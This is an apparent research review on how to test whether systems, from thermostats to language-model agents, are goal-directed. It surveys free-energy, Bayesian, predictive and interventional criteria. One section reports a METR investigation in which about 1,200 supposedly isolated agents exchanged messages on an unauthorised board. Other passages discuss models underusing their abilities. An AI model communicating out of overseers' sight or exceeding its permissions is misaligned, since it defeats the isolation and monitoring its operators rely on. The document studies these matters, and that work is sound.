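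### What is left for the blanket to do

To calculate the rat's scores, we needed a model of the maze, two possible actions and a preference distribution. We never checked whether the rat's receptors and muscles screen its brain from its surroundings. If a physiologist measured this and found that much of the dependence between inside and outside remained, as with Pearson's spots, the model would still predict which arm the rat enters. The calculation does require an interface, so that we know which variables count as observations and which as actions. Levine specifies them, as engineers usually do.

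A proponent can fairly reply that planning requires a planner, so someone has to draw this interface, and a blanket is a principled way to draw it. I think this is right but limited, and Kirchhoff and colleagues claim little more when they say that a blanket alone doesn't make a system autonomous. On this reading, the blanket marks the system's boundary, roughly as skin does in an ordinary description of an animal, but something else makes the system an agent.

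Friston and colleagues make the more ambitious claim that preferences and planning are not additions, because expected free energy follows from what it is to be a certain kind of thing. They also show that several established theories are special cases of expected free energy. It reduces to the rule statisticians use to design informative experiments if we ignore preferences, and to expected utility if we ignore what an agent might learn. If they are right, a single account that starts from the blanket would cover both curiosity and desire.

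The unification is a good reason to use the formula as a modelling tool, but as an account of where goals come from, the formula has the same weakness as the steady-state version. In the proof, the expected free energy of a course of action equals the surprisal of the particle taking it, so the best-scoring behaviour is by definition the most probable. The preference distribution in the proof is the overall probability of the particle's sensory trajectories, so it describes what usually happens to the particle. In the simulations, researchers replace this with a distribution they choose themselves, which lets an agent prefer something it has never experienced.

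Friston and colleagues could answer that the derived distribution describes a thing's characteristic behaviour, which for most organisms largely matches the behaviour they prefer. The two often match, but someone with chronic insomnia characteristically lies awake at three in the morning when they would prefer to be asleep.

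## Tests of goal-directedness that do not start from a boundary

Someone with insomnia may give up coffee, buy a new mattress and ask her doctor for pills. We can infer from these efforts that she wants to sleep, even though she still lies awake most nights. Several researchers have tried to make this kind of evidence precise. They check whether a system's actions fit its beliefs, whether attributing a goal to it helps to predict its choices, or whether its behaviour changes when its actions have new effects, rather than deriving a goal from the states it usually occupies.

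A thermostat is useful for comparing these tests because it regulates a room without being goal-directed in the sense used so far. Suppose it checks the room once an hour. If the reading is below 20 degrees, it sends a signal that runs the heater for that hour, and if the reading is above 20, it sends one that runs the air conditioner. The thermometer is faulty and puts the room on the wrong side of 20 one time in ten. The weather changes so much that at the next check the room is equally likely to be too cold or too warm, whatever the thermostat did earlier. Later, an electrician swaps the wires, so that the heating signal starts the air conditioner and the cooling signal starts the heater.

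### Beliefs that follow Bayes' rule

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, start with a "machine", which is anything whose internal states change in response to inputs. An interpretation map assigns each internal state a belief, which is a probability distribution over some hidden feature of the world. We also have to supply a model of how that feature changes and what inputs it produces. The map and the model must fit together so that each input changes the belief as Bayes' rule requires.

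For a machine with finitely many states, the condition is

P(h, s | y) = P(s | y) · ψ(h | y′)

Here y is the machine's current state, s is the next input, and h is the hidden state of the world when that input arrives. y′ is a state the machine can enter from y after receiving s, and ψ(h | y′) is the probability of h under the belief that the map assigns to y′. The other two probabilities come from the model and the belief assigned to y. In words, the belief after an input must be the one Bayes' rule gives when applied to the belief before it.

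The thermostat has two states, "heat" and "cool", which depend only on the last reading. Let "heat" encode a belief of 90 per cent that the room is too cold, and "cool" a belief of 10 per cent. Under the model, before any reading, the probability of a cold reading is 0.5, and the probability that the reading is cold and the room is too cold is 0.45. Since 0.45 = 0.5 × 0.9, the condition holds in this case, and the other cases work the same way.

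The condition can fail with a different model. Suppose we treat the thermostat as assuming that the room's temperature never changes. A second cold reading should then raise its belief that the room is cold from 90 per cent to nearly 99. But the thermostat is in the same state after one cold reading as after two, so a map from states to beliefs could give the right belief both times only if that belief were completely certain.

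To add goals, Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, use a standard kind of decision problem, in which an agent can't see the state of the world directly and receives rewards that depend on that state and on its actions. A system solves the problem if its beliefs meet the condition above and, in every state y,

ω(y) = π*(ψ(y))

where ω(y) is what the system does in that state and π* gives the best action for any belief, counting future rewards. Suppose the reward is 1 for an hour in which the room moves towards 20 degrees and −1 for an hour in which it moves away. After a cold reading, heating has an expected reward of 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, and cooling has one of −0.8. The choice doesn't affect later readings, so heating is best. We can therefore consistently interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is probably too cold and wanting it at 20 degrees.

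The interpretation depends only on what is inside the thermostat, which doesn't change when the electrician swaps the wires. The thermostat therefore still passes, but it is now interpreted as having a false belief about what its signals do. This improves on the free energy derivation, where, as Biehl and Virgo point out, the model comes from the actual environment and so can't differ from it. That derivation implied that a miswired thermostat that settled at 8 degrees preferred that temperature. Under a consistent interpretation, the thermostat's goal can stay at 20 degrees while the room gets colder, so it can fail to reach that goal.

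However, the goal is not unique. We can also interpret the same thermostat as wanting the room as far from 20 degrees as possible and believing that the wires are already crossed. Under this interpretation, it heats a cold room because it expects that to make the room colder. Both interpretations satisfy both equations, whichever way the wires run. Virgo and colleagues accept that a system's internal dynamics can't determine which interpretation is correct, and suggest that the wider context might, such as what a designer intended or what evolution selected for. That is sensible, but it means we learn the goal from the designer and use the equations only to check that the thermostat could have it.

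The test is also too lenient in some cases and too strict in others. A rock passes because it can do only one thing, which is therefore always the best thing available to it. Virgo and colleagues show that if a machine with finitely many states can move from any state to any other after any input, however rarely, all its states must encode the same belief. If the thermostat's relay jumped to the wrong position once in a million readings, its beliefs about the room could no longer change with its readings. Both papers deal only with exact reasoning, but a practical test has to allow for mistakes.

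### How well a goal predicts a choice

Unlike a pass-or-fail test, a score for goal-directedness can allow for mistakes. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues propose one called maximum entropy goal-directedness in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. The researcher specifies a choice, the information available when the system makes it, and a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. She then works out how agents at every level of competence would behave if they pursued that utility, and finds the level that best predicts the system's actual choices.

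For a single choice, the predicted probability of option d in situation s is proportional to

exp(β · E[U | d, s])

where E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of the option. When β is zero, every option is equally likely, and as β rises, the prediction concentrates on the best one. Of all the ways to behave that achieve a given average utility, this is the most random, so it assumes nothing about the system beyond its level of success. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that the best prediction gives to the actual choices, minus the same average for a prediction of pure chance.

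The thermostat sends the right signal 90 per cent of the time. If the utility is 1 for the right signal and −1 for the wrong one, the best-fitting β is ln 3, which predicts the right signal with a probability of 0.9. The score is

0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 = 0.37 nats

If the thermostat were right 80 per cent of the time, it would score 0.19. One that was always right would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that sent signals at random would score zero.

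These figures depend on which variables we include. The thermostat scores 0.37 when we treat the room's true temperature as the information behind its choice, but 0.69 when we use the thermometer's reading instead, because it always makes the best choice given that reading. MacDermott and colleagues similarly warn that any system that behaves in a fixed way gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing its own actions, so a researcher has to choose outcomes further removed from those actions.

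Distance matters because of a theorem in the same paper. If some variables screen a decision from a later outcome, the decision scores at least as high for those variables as for the outcome. Suppose the time a commuter leaves home affects which train she catches, and affects her punctuality in no other way. Her decision about when to leave then scores at least as high for catching that train as for arriving on time. Similarly, if a system's active states screened its decisions from everything outside, those decisions would score at least as high for producing the active states as for any outcome outside. The highest score therefore tends to move towards the boundary, even when the system's goal lies well beyond it.

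MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in a simulated grid of 40 squares, where the agent had to reach a goal without being blown over a cliff. As they made its moves more random, the score fell towards zero. When they made the task easier by extending the goal over more squares, the best policy's score for the true goal also fell, because more policies could now do well by luck. But the score stayed high when a program searched for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour. The agent headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the real one predicted its moves better.

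After the electrician swaps the wires, the thermostat acts correctly for the room only 10 per cent of the time. Its score is still 0.37, because the measure counts working against a utility function as much as pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version, which would give −0.37. Neither version is a good guide to the thermostat's goal, because the unsigned one can't distinguish a well-heated room from a badly chilled one, and the signed one reverses the goal although nothing inside the thermostat has changed.

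### Changing what an action does

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use the response to such a change as their test of agency. They define an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. This is very close to what "goal-directedness" has meant in this report, but they also describe experiments to test whether a system has it.

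In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares, and the cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends three times out of four and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it sets off to the right, it finds cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent, of the time. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three times out of four, it finds cheese only 30 per cent of the time by setting off to the right, and 70 per cent by setting off to the left. A mouse that wants cheese, and has had enough trials to learn about the ice, should then set off to the left, away from where the cheese usually is.

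Further changes help to identify the goal. A researcher could hand out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ended up. If the mouse then stopped adjusting to the ice, its position must have mattered only as a way to get cheese. She also has to check that the adjustment depends on its consequences. A garden gate's hinge gets stiffer in a wetter climate, but it would do so even if no gate were attached.

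The thermostat fails this test because it keeps sending the signal for heat when the reading is cold, even after the wires are crossed. A person who reads the same faulty thermometer and works the same two switches behaves identically to the thermostat until the electrician comes, so the two get the same predictive score. The table shows what happens once she knows the wires are crossed.

| | Thermostat, wires correct | Thermostat, wires crossed | Person who knows the wires are crossed |
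|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with wanting 20 degrees | yes | yes, with a false belief about the wires | yes, with a true belief |
| Predictive score, with sign | 0.37 | −0.37 | 0.37 |
| Signal after a cold reading | heat | heat | cooling |

The answer changes if we count the thermostat's designers as part of the system. If they had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built the thermostat differently, so Kenton and colleagues classify the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. A young squirrel that buries nuts for a winter it has never seen may be a similar case. If nuts started to rot underground, the squirrel might keep burying them, while natural selection changed the habit over many generations. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. This explains why we naturally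 say that a thermostat is for keeping a room warm, even though its designers are the ones who can adapt.

To guarantee correct results, Kenton and colleagues assume that every agent chooses the best available behaviour after every change, that it can find out about the change, and that researchers can alter how each variable responds to the others however they like. No animal always chooses the best behaviour, and few experiments could give researchers that much control. If the assumptions don't hold, the procedure can classify something as an agent when it isn't one. A negative result also depends on how much chance the system has had to learn. For example, the person at the switches would also chill the room until she noticed the cold or someone told her about the wires.

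Passing a single test of this kind is weak evidence of a goal, because a system could pass it with one added fixed response. Suppose the thermostat has a working thermometer, and we add a circuit that swaps its signals whenever the room has been moving away from 20 degrees for two hours. The thermostat can now cope with crossed wires, but the new response would not help if the heater broke.

### What a flexible agent must know

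Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that if an agent does well enough after a large range of changes to its environment, its behaviour determines an approximate causal model of that environment. Such a model describes which variables affect which others and how strongly.

Suppose a doctor has to choose between two treatments. The first cures half of all patients. The second cures only patients with a certain gene, and we want to know what fraction of them she thinks it cures. We tell her what share of all patients have the gene, and vary that share. When it is low, she prescribes the first treatment to everyone, and at 62.5 per cent she switches to the second. If she is trying to cure as many patients as possible, the two treatments must look equally good to her at that point, so 0.625 times her estimate equals 0.5. We can therefore infer from her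 choices alone that her estimate is 0.8. The proof repeats this method, mixing pairs of changes in varying proportions and using each switch to calculate another probability.

Levine sets out the theorem's assumptions. The utility function is known. The decision affects utility directly, without changing the parts of the environment that utility also depends on, so the agent doesn't have to plan for long chains of consequences. The changes include resetting any variable in the environment and hiding some of what the agent observes, and the agent always knows which change is in force. Its regret, the gap between the utility it achieves and the best achievable after that change, never exceeds some limit. Under these assumptions, the theorem holds for almost all environments. If regret is always zero, the causal model is exact for everything that affects utility. For small limits, the model's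 error grows in proportion to the limit.

The thermostat does not meet these conditions. Suppose the electrician crosses the wires on some days and not on others, and each morning announces the probability that they are crossed. A person who wanted the room at 20 degrees would swap her signals when that probability passed one half. The thermostat never swaps its signals, so we have no switching point from which to calculate anything.

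In the free energy derivation, a system encodes a model of its surroundings because it has a boundary and persists. Here the model follows from the system's competence in changing circumstances, which is better evidence that the system has a use for it. The theorem does not specify how the system stores this information, or whether it does so in any form we would recognise. Levine also describes a later result by Richens, Everitt and David Abel, which shows that if an agent can pursue long sequences of sub-goals, the environment's behaviour can again be calculated from the agent's. The possible error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sequence length, so sequences four times as long would halve it.

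The theorem takes the utility function as given, so it doesn't solve the problem of the thermostat with two interpretations. Someone who wants the room far from 20 degrees but always takes "crossed" to mean "uncrossed" would send the same signals as the person in the table. If she could see the results, she would soon notice that the room was getting more comfortable, so to keep this interpretation we would have to suppose that she misread the results too. With each new opportunity for her to learn, we would have to suppose another mistake. The perverse interpretation never becomes impossible, but we have the same reason to reject it as we have to reject other elaborate explanations of simple facts.

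### Whether goal-directedness is objective

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly by offering counterexamples to MacDermott and colleagues. In one, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Moving randomly then works as well as any other way of reaching the black hole, so Rajcic and Søgaard say that we can't distinguish it from optimal pursuit. They think that whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how we set up the model.

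If the mouse has a utility of 1 for reaching the black hole, going left and going right both have an expected utility of 1, so the formula assigns each a probability of one half for any value of β. This is the same as pure chance, so the score is ln 0.5 − ln 0.5 = 0, even for a mouse that always turns left. The measure therefore doesn't wrongly classify the mouse as a collector.

Rajcic and Søgaard observe that, in a similar case, zero is also the highest score available, so every way of behaving counts as equally goal-directed. They are right that a score of zero doesn't prove that the mouse has no such goal. But MacDermott and colleagues present the score as a measure of evidence, and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. A mouse that wanted to reach the black hole and a mouse that wanted to avoid it might behave identically in this grid. To tell them apart,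 we would have to change the grid so that only one direction led to the black hole.

Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or an end to its hunger. The simulated agent on the cliff raises the same difficulty, because a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the one its designers gave it. Experiments can rule out some descriptions. If we put a warm lamp next to the thermostat's thermometer, the thermostat will cool an already cold room, so it responds to the reading rather than to the room. But we can always invent finer descriptions that no experiment has yet separated. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement shows only how well a system fits the framework we used to model it.

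This is partly right. The thermostat scored 0.37 or 0.69 depending on the variables chosen, so there is no single number for how goal-directed it is. But once the variables are specified, anyone who does the calculation will get the same result. The thermostat's failure to change its signals also doesn't depend on whether we describe its goal as a room at 20 degrees or as a comfortable house. Rajcic and Søgaard don't dismiss the measures as useless, but want researchers to be open about the assumptions behind them and to study behaviour in realistic simulations.

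They also object that the calculations become unmanageable when agents respond to each other. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each has to consider what the other will do, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical limit, but a quantity can be objective even if it is very hard to calculate.

Looking for a goal inside the system may not avoid these difficulties. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as a sign that networks don't store goals in a directly readable form, because many different sets of weights can do the same job. The result is rather weak evidence about agents, since the networks only sorted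 data points into two groups, which needn't involve a goal, and a better classifier might have succeeded. Their more persuasive argument is about a mouse that has learned to look for cheese by looking for something yellow. Its brain needn't represent cheese, so we would have to study its surroundings as well to find out what its search was for.

### Deciding what to test

All these tests require a division between the agent and its environment. Biehl and Virgo start with a system whose inputs and outputs are already known, and say that a fuller account would first have to identify the system, perhaps by finding a boundary. MacDermott and colleagues choose which variables to treat as decisions. Kenton and colleagues can discover which variables are decisions, but only among those that researchers have already listed and know how to manipulate.

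A Markov blanket might supply the division, with sensory states as inputs and active states as outputs. A badly chosen blanket, such as one around half a cell, would then matter little, because the system inside it could fail the test.

The division also has to last long enough for a test. In his thesis, Biehl argues that we need a consistent way of identifying an entity over time before we can attribute a series of perceptions and actions to it, and that any goal would show up only in such a series. He points out that the blankets in Friston's 2013 paper identify an entity at each moment but don't determine which entity at the next moment is the same one. In the Game of Life, for example, small patterns called gliders travel across the grid, and if two collide and one emerges, it isn't clear which of the two it is. Biehl instead looks for patterns that extend through space and time, in which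 every part makes every other part more probable. He notes that soap bubbles also have this property, so we would still need to test for goals afterward.

When more than one division is possible, we can test each one. Suppose the thermostat's owner comes home to a freezing house and calls the electrician back to fix the crossed wires. The thermostat and its owner have together adapted to the fault, so the pair passes the intervention test. The owner will still keep the room near 20 degrees if we take away the thermostat and give her the two switches. But the thermostat can't correct for crossed wires without her, so if it happens again while she is away, the house will stay cold until she returns.

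## What a criterion needs in order to apply to artificial systems

People can disagree about what they are testing when they test a language-model agent, whereas it is easy to say whether we are testing a thermostat alone or together with its owner. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. To turn the model into an agent, a developer runs it in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the longer text and writes another command.

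Suppose a woman asks an agent of this kind to get her to Lisbon cheaply for a meeting on Friday. The agent searches for trains and flights, keeps notes in a file and buys a ticket. If anything here has the goal of getting her to Lisbon, it could be the network, the conversation, the whole loop or, if several agents share the work, the group.

### Four candidate boundaries

| Boundary | Sensory states | Active states | What persists | What a goal would belong to |
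|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network during one computation | the text so far | the probabilities for the next token | the weights | at most, the choice of one token |
| One running conversation | the user's messages | the replies | the transcript | the assistant in that conversation |
| The loop with its tools and memory | web pages, error messages, the user's messages | searches, purchases, messages | notes, files and settings | the working system as a whole |
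| A group of communicating agents | whatever reaches any member from outside | whatever any member does outside the group | shared records and a division of labour | the group, perhaps as well as its members |

The network computes each token using its weights, the numbers set during training. Anything it keeps afterwards could be recomputed from the text. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) calls a model in this basic form stateless and contrasts it with an agent, which embeds the model in a persistent loop. The network can work towards Friday's meeting only if the text mentions the meeting at each computation.

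The same network can also run two conversations at once, one bargaining for the buyer of a car and the other for the seller. The weights are identical, so the goal in each conversation must depend on its transcript. This favours attributing the goal to the conversation rather than the network. But a conversation has two parties, and it isn't obvious whether the boundary should include the user. Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024), in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, describe a model in which user and computer are both agents and each is the other's environment. They also describe models in which only the user counts as an agent, or only the computer, or only an interface between the two. These are options for a designer, and the paper offers no test for which is true.

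The loop can outlast both the conversation and the network. If the developer installs a newer model, the agent can read its notes and carry on looking for a ticket, much as a cell carries on after replacing its molecules. It is hard to decide whether the notes are part of the agent or part of its surroundings. Suppose a colleague changes "Lisbon" to "Porto" in the file, and the agent starts looking for tickets to Porto. The colleague has changed the agent's goal if the file is part of the agent, but has misled it about what the user wants if the file is part of its surroundings. The agent does the same thing in either case. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) repeats the criticism that Markov blankets suit open systems badly when their boundaries are porous or short-lived. A software agent that gains and loses tools during a task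 is a good example of such a system.

De Vries (2026) writes in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* that several active-inference agents can, under suitable conditions, be described as a single larger agent, and he gives a team of football-playing robots as an example. Being describable as an agent doesn't make the team one, for the same reason that it didn't make the Watt governor one.

### Why a calculator passes

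Engineers can record everything that enters and leaves a program, which makes a blanket very easy to find. Let mₜ be the program's internal state at step t, sₜ its input, aₜ its output and eₜ the state of the rest of the world. The program's next state depends on its present state and its input. The world's next state depends on its own present state and the program's output. If the program and the world start out independent, the probability of a whole history is

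P(m, e, s, a) = [p(m₁) ∏ p(aₜ | mₜ) p(mₜ₊₁ | mₜ, sₜ)] × [p(e₁) ∏ p(sₜ | eₜ) p(eₜ₊₁ | eₜ, aₜ)]

where ∏ means that we multiply over all the steps. Once we fix the record of inputs and outputs, the first bracket varies only with the inside and the second only with the outside. The record therefore screens one from the other. This is a blanket made of histories, as in the newer version of the free energy principle, and the argument doesn't depend on what the program does.

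A pocket calculator meets these conditions. Someone who knows every key pressed since it was switched on, and everything it has displayed, can learn nothing more about the world by opening it. The keys are its sensory states, the display is its active state, and it may last for decades. But it isn't trying to tell its owner the answer, because if she habitually misread a 7 as a 1, it would go on displaying 7s in the same way.

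Training stores a great deal about the world in a language model's weights. Someone who examined them might learn how far Lisbon is from Porto even if the conversation never mentioned it, so the transcript alone doesn't screen the network from the world. A currency converter sold with last year's exchange rates has the same problem. We can restore the screening by treating the weights as already known, or by extending the record back to cover everything that shaped them, but neither makes the model any more or less of an agent. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) defines a similar boundary for agents that are themselves computations, and compares it to a Markov blanket. Such a boundary helps describe how a program is embedded in its surroundings, but it doesn't distinguish agents from calculators, which also have one.

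The record of a system's inputs and outputs also has to be complete, and engineers can wrongly believe that it is. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines OpenAI agents involved in an incident at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. A record of only the intended inputs and outputs would have missed this traffic, so one agent's internal state could have carried information about another's that was not in the record. Because the agents communicated, it would also have been wrong to count their runs as 1,200 independent trials.

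The 1,200 may still have been separate agents, just as people who write to each other remain separate people. Evidence that a group has a goal would have to be more like an example in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026). In a cross-section of a newt's kidney tubule, eight to ten cells normally surround the central channel. When researchers produce newts with larger cells, fewer cells form the same structure, and when the cells are enormous, a single cell bends around to enclose the channel. The tubule comes out the same even though the cells build it differently. A comparable experiment on software agents would remove half of a group and test whether the rest reorganised to finish the same job.

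### Language models as active-inference agents

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, draw a much wider boundary. They treat a language model's outputs as its active states and its training texts as its sensory states. People post the model's writing online, carry out plans it has suggested, feed its output into other software and pick up ideas from it. The world changes a little as a result, people write about it, and some of their writing ends up in the training text of a later model.

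In 2023 this feedback loop was slow, because developers trained a new generation of models only about once a year and the effects of the old one mostly didn't feed into the new one's training. Kulveit and colleagues call language models atypical active-inference agents because they act on the world but mostly can't perceive the results. They expected developers to close this gap for commercial reasons, for example by training models on their own conversations with users. On their account, the model would then learn to make the world match its predictions.

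The travel agent closes a different kind of loop. When it tries to book a flight that has sold out, it finds out within seconds, but it receives this information as text and its weights don't change. Kulveit and colleagues consider similar cases, such as a chatbot that can search the web, only a minimal version of what they have in mind.

Their prediction about closing the larger loop is less secure than it looks. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that the Lisbon train leaves at nine, when it leaves at ten, and so many people repeat this online that the next model assigns the error a higher probability. Prediction error has fallen, partly because the texts have moved towards the prediction. But ordinary training for text prediction adjusts a network to fit existing texts and does not reward it for making later texts easier to predict. We could test for a goal by blocking the effect of the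 model's outputs on later training. If the developers removed the repeated error from the training text, a network that merely fitted the text would go back to predicting "ten", whereas one that was trying to spread its prediction would have a reason to find another way to do so. Training that rewards a system for later results could produce the second kind of behaviour, but the goal would come from the reward and not from the boundary.

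Kulveit and colleagues were partly answering Giovanni Pezzulo and others, who accept that organisms and generative AI both rely on generative models but think an organism learns its model by acting in the world for its own purposes, which gives it a basic understanding and a sense that things matter. Kulveit and colleagues reply that tighter feedback may remove most of this difference. Tighter feedback could change how a system learns, but it is much less clear why it would make anything matter to the system.

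In later work, Pezzulo and Michael Levin put living things and machines on one scale. Following the psychologist William James, they define intelligence as reaching a fixed goal by variable means, which is close to goal-directedness. They compare systems by their "cognitive light cones", which represent how far the goals a system can pursue extend in space and time. A bacterium's cone covers the sugar around it, while a person can work to stabilise food prices in the century after she dies. For language models, this measure has to depend on what the system can work towards, because a user can type "stabilise food prices until 2126" whether or not the model can pursue that goal.

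Foster distinguishes agents built on language models from older programs by how their plans are made. An older program might keep a cluster of computers running by checking for faults and applying corrections that a developer wrote in advance. The travel agent composes its plan after the user makes a request, and no developer has listed the possible plans. Foster admits that the network inside is still a fixed function while it runs. The distinction is useful to engineers, who can't inspect a plan before it exists. But an agent could write an original plan and then follow it regardless of error messages, so the plan's originality is weak evidence that the agent is pursuing the outcome.

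### Measurements on language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue the goal it has been given. Their score is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is what random choices would achieve, and R* is what the model would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of three blocks, which are 6, 7 and 8 centimetres tall. Random choices give an average height of 14 centimetres. If a model is good enough at measuring to average 14.8 but actually averages 14.4, it scores 0.5. A model that measures so badly that 14.4 is the best it could do would score 1 with the same towers.

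The model works in a simulated world of blocks, where each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height. If it measures the 7- and 8-centimetre blocks once each, it will put them in the wrong order about 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.2 per cent if it averages nine measurements of each. To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately, such as measuring one block, and then simulated how well a model with those abilities would do on the whole task. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task for three, four and five blocks.

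Most of the models that Everitt and colleagues tested fell short of full goal-directedness. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then took only one per block. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four main tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait. When told to "really go for it", Gemini 2.0 Flash did better but still performed well below what its abilities allowed.

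This is good evidence that a language model can have an ability without fully using it. However, a low score needn't mean that a model lacks goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block nine times. The study tested only for the goal in the prompt. The models it tested are also old now, and it left out the "thinking" models of the time because those models often made up the environment's responses.

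Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both the behaviour and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model. They gave it a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and the model made more mistakes on larger grids and on those with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just repeating a fixed route.

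Some of the grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always collected the key and reached the goal. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the model still collected the key in 17 per cent of runs. The drop from 100 to 17 per cent is evidence of goal-directedness, because the model mostly stopped fetching the key once it was useless. But 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. When the model had two equally short routes and a useless key lay on one of them, it picked up the key 67 per cent of the time, whereas we might expect an agent indifferent to the key to do so about half the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games.

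They then trained a second, smaller network to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. It identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly, and usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one, so the model may often have been heading for the goal on an inaccurate map. After the model had reasoned about its move, the accuracy of the reconstruction fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while the model's next move became easier to predict.

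Researchers may be able to extract a map that the model doesn't use. To check, Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing activity in a single layer, at some of the positions from which they had read the map, didn't change the model's moves. Replacing it in every layer did, but only at the part of the text that described the grid or just before the answer. They call these experiments preliminary. The evidence that the model contains a map is therefore stronger than the evidence that the map guides its moves.

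Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to detect goal-directedness from internal activity alone. They trained two versions of Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, one with feedback on every token and the other with feedback on a single random token per text. The sparse feedback was meant to imitate occasional rewards, which they associate with goal-directedness. They then trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart and tested it on models trained on different problems. It rated models that had received feedback on one token per text as most likely to have had sparse feedback, followed by those with ten tokens and then those with every token.

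Xu and Rivera call the evidence preliminary and the results somewhat noisy. Even a perfect classifier, though, would show only how a developer had trained the network. A randomly chosen token isn't an outcome the model can work towards, and nobody tested whether the versions with sparse feedback adapted better when their actions had new consequences.

### Six requirements

The ways in which earlier criteria failed suggest what a better one would need to do.

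1. Fix the boundary before looking for a goal. Otherwise we can find an agent in half a cell, or in whichever water tank suits the story.
2. State the scale, meaning which system we are testing and over what period. A loop may pursue something that no single computation in it does.
3. Change what the system's actions lead to, and see whether its behaviour changes. The thermostat with crossed wires went on signalling for heat.
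4. Define success separately from persistence. A hunger striker can get what she wants and die, and a software agent can run for weeks without buying a ticket.
5. Compare the proposed goal with what the designer and the user want, since the behaviour may reflect their goals and not the system's.
6. Say in advance which results would count against the goal. Nothing that salmon did could have refuted the claim that they were following their most probable course of life.

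A test of the travel agent could meet the first two requirements by treating the loop, including the notes file, as the system from the woman's request until Friday. Three accounts of what the agent is doing then lead to different predictions.

| Change | It is trying to get her to the meeting | It is trying to get a confirmation page | It is following a fixed routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual train has sold out | finds another way to arrive in time | books any ticket it can | stops or repeats the search |
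| The site confirms a ticket for Saturday | cancels it and tries again | stops | stops |
| A friend offers her a lift, and she accepts | stops looking for tickets | books a ticket anyway | books a ticket anyway |

If the agent stopped after booking the Saturday ticket, that would count against the first account, provided it had read the date. We would also have to check that it was able to cancel tickets, for the same reason that Everitt and colleagues measured ability separately. The three changes in the table are rather ordinary, and a language model has probably read about many people coping with them. More unusual changes would better test whether it can do more than repeat what those people did.

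Even if an agent always behaved as the first account predicts, it might only be serving the woman's goal. López-Díaz and Gershenson follow the view that the function of a conventional artefact, such as a hammer or a thermostat, comes from its user or designer. Levine agrees that this view suits calculators and compilers but thinks it fits AI agents less well. He observes that when an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

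A human travel agent also gets her task from a customer, yet she still has the goal of completing it. A goal can therefore belong to a system even if somebody else supplied it. It is more useful to look at what the system does when the possible sources of its goal conflict. If the woman writes that the meeting has moved to Porto and the artificial agent changes its search, its goal was to do what she asked, and Lisbon was only a means. If it keeps steering customers towards one airline whatever they ask for, the preference doesn't come from them. It might come from a designer who earns a commission. To find out, we could tell the agent that the commission has ended, or compare it with a version trained without that incentive. The useless key is another example of conflict, because neither the user's instructions nor the layout of the grid gave the model a reason to fetch it.

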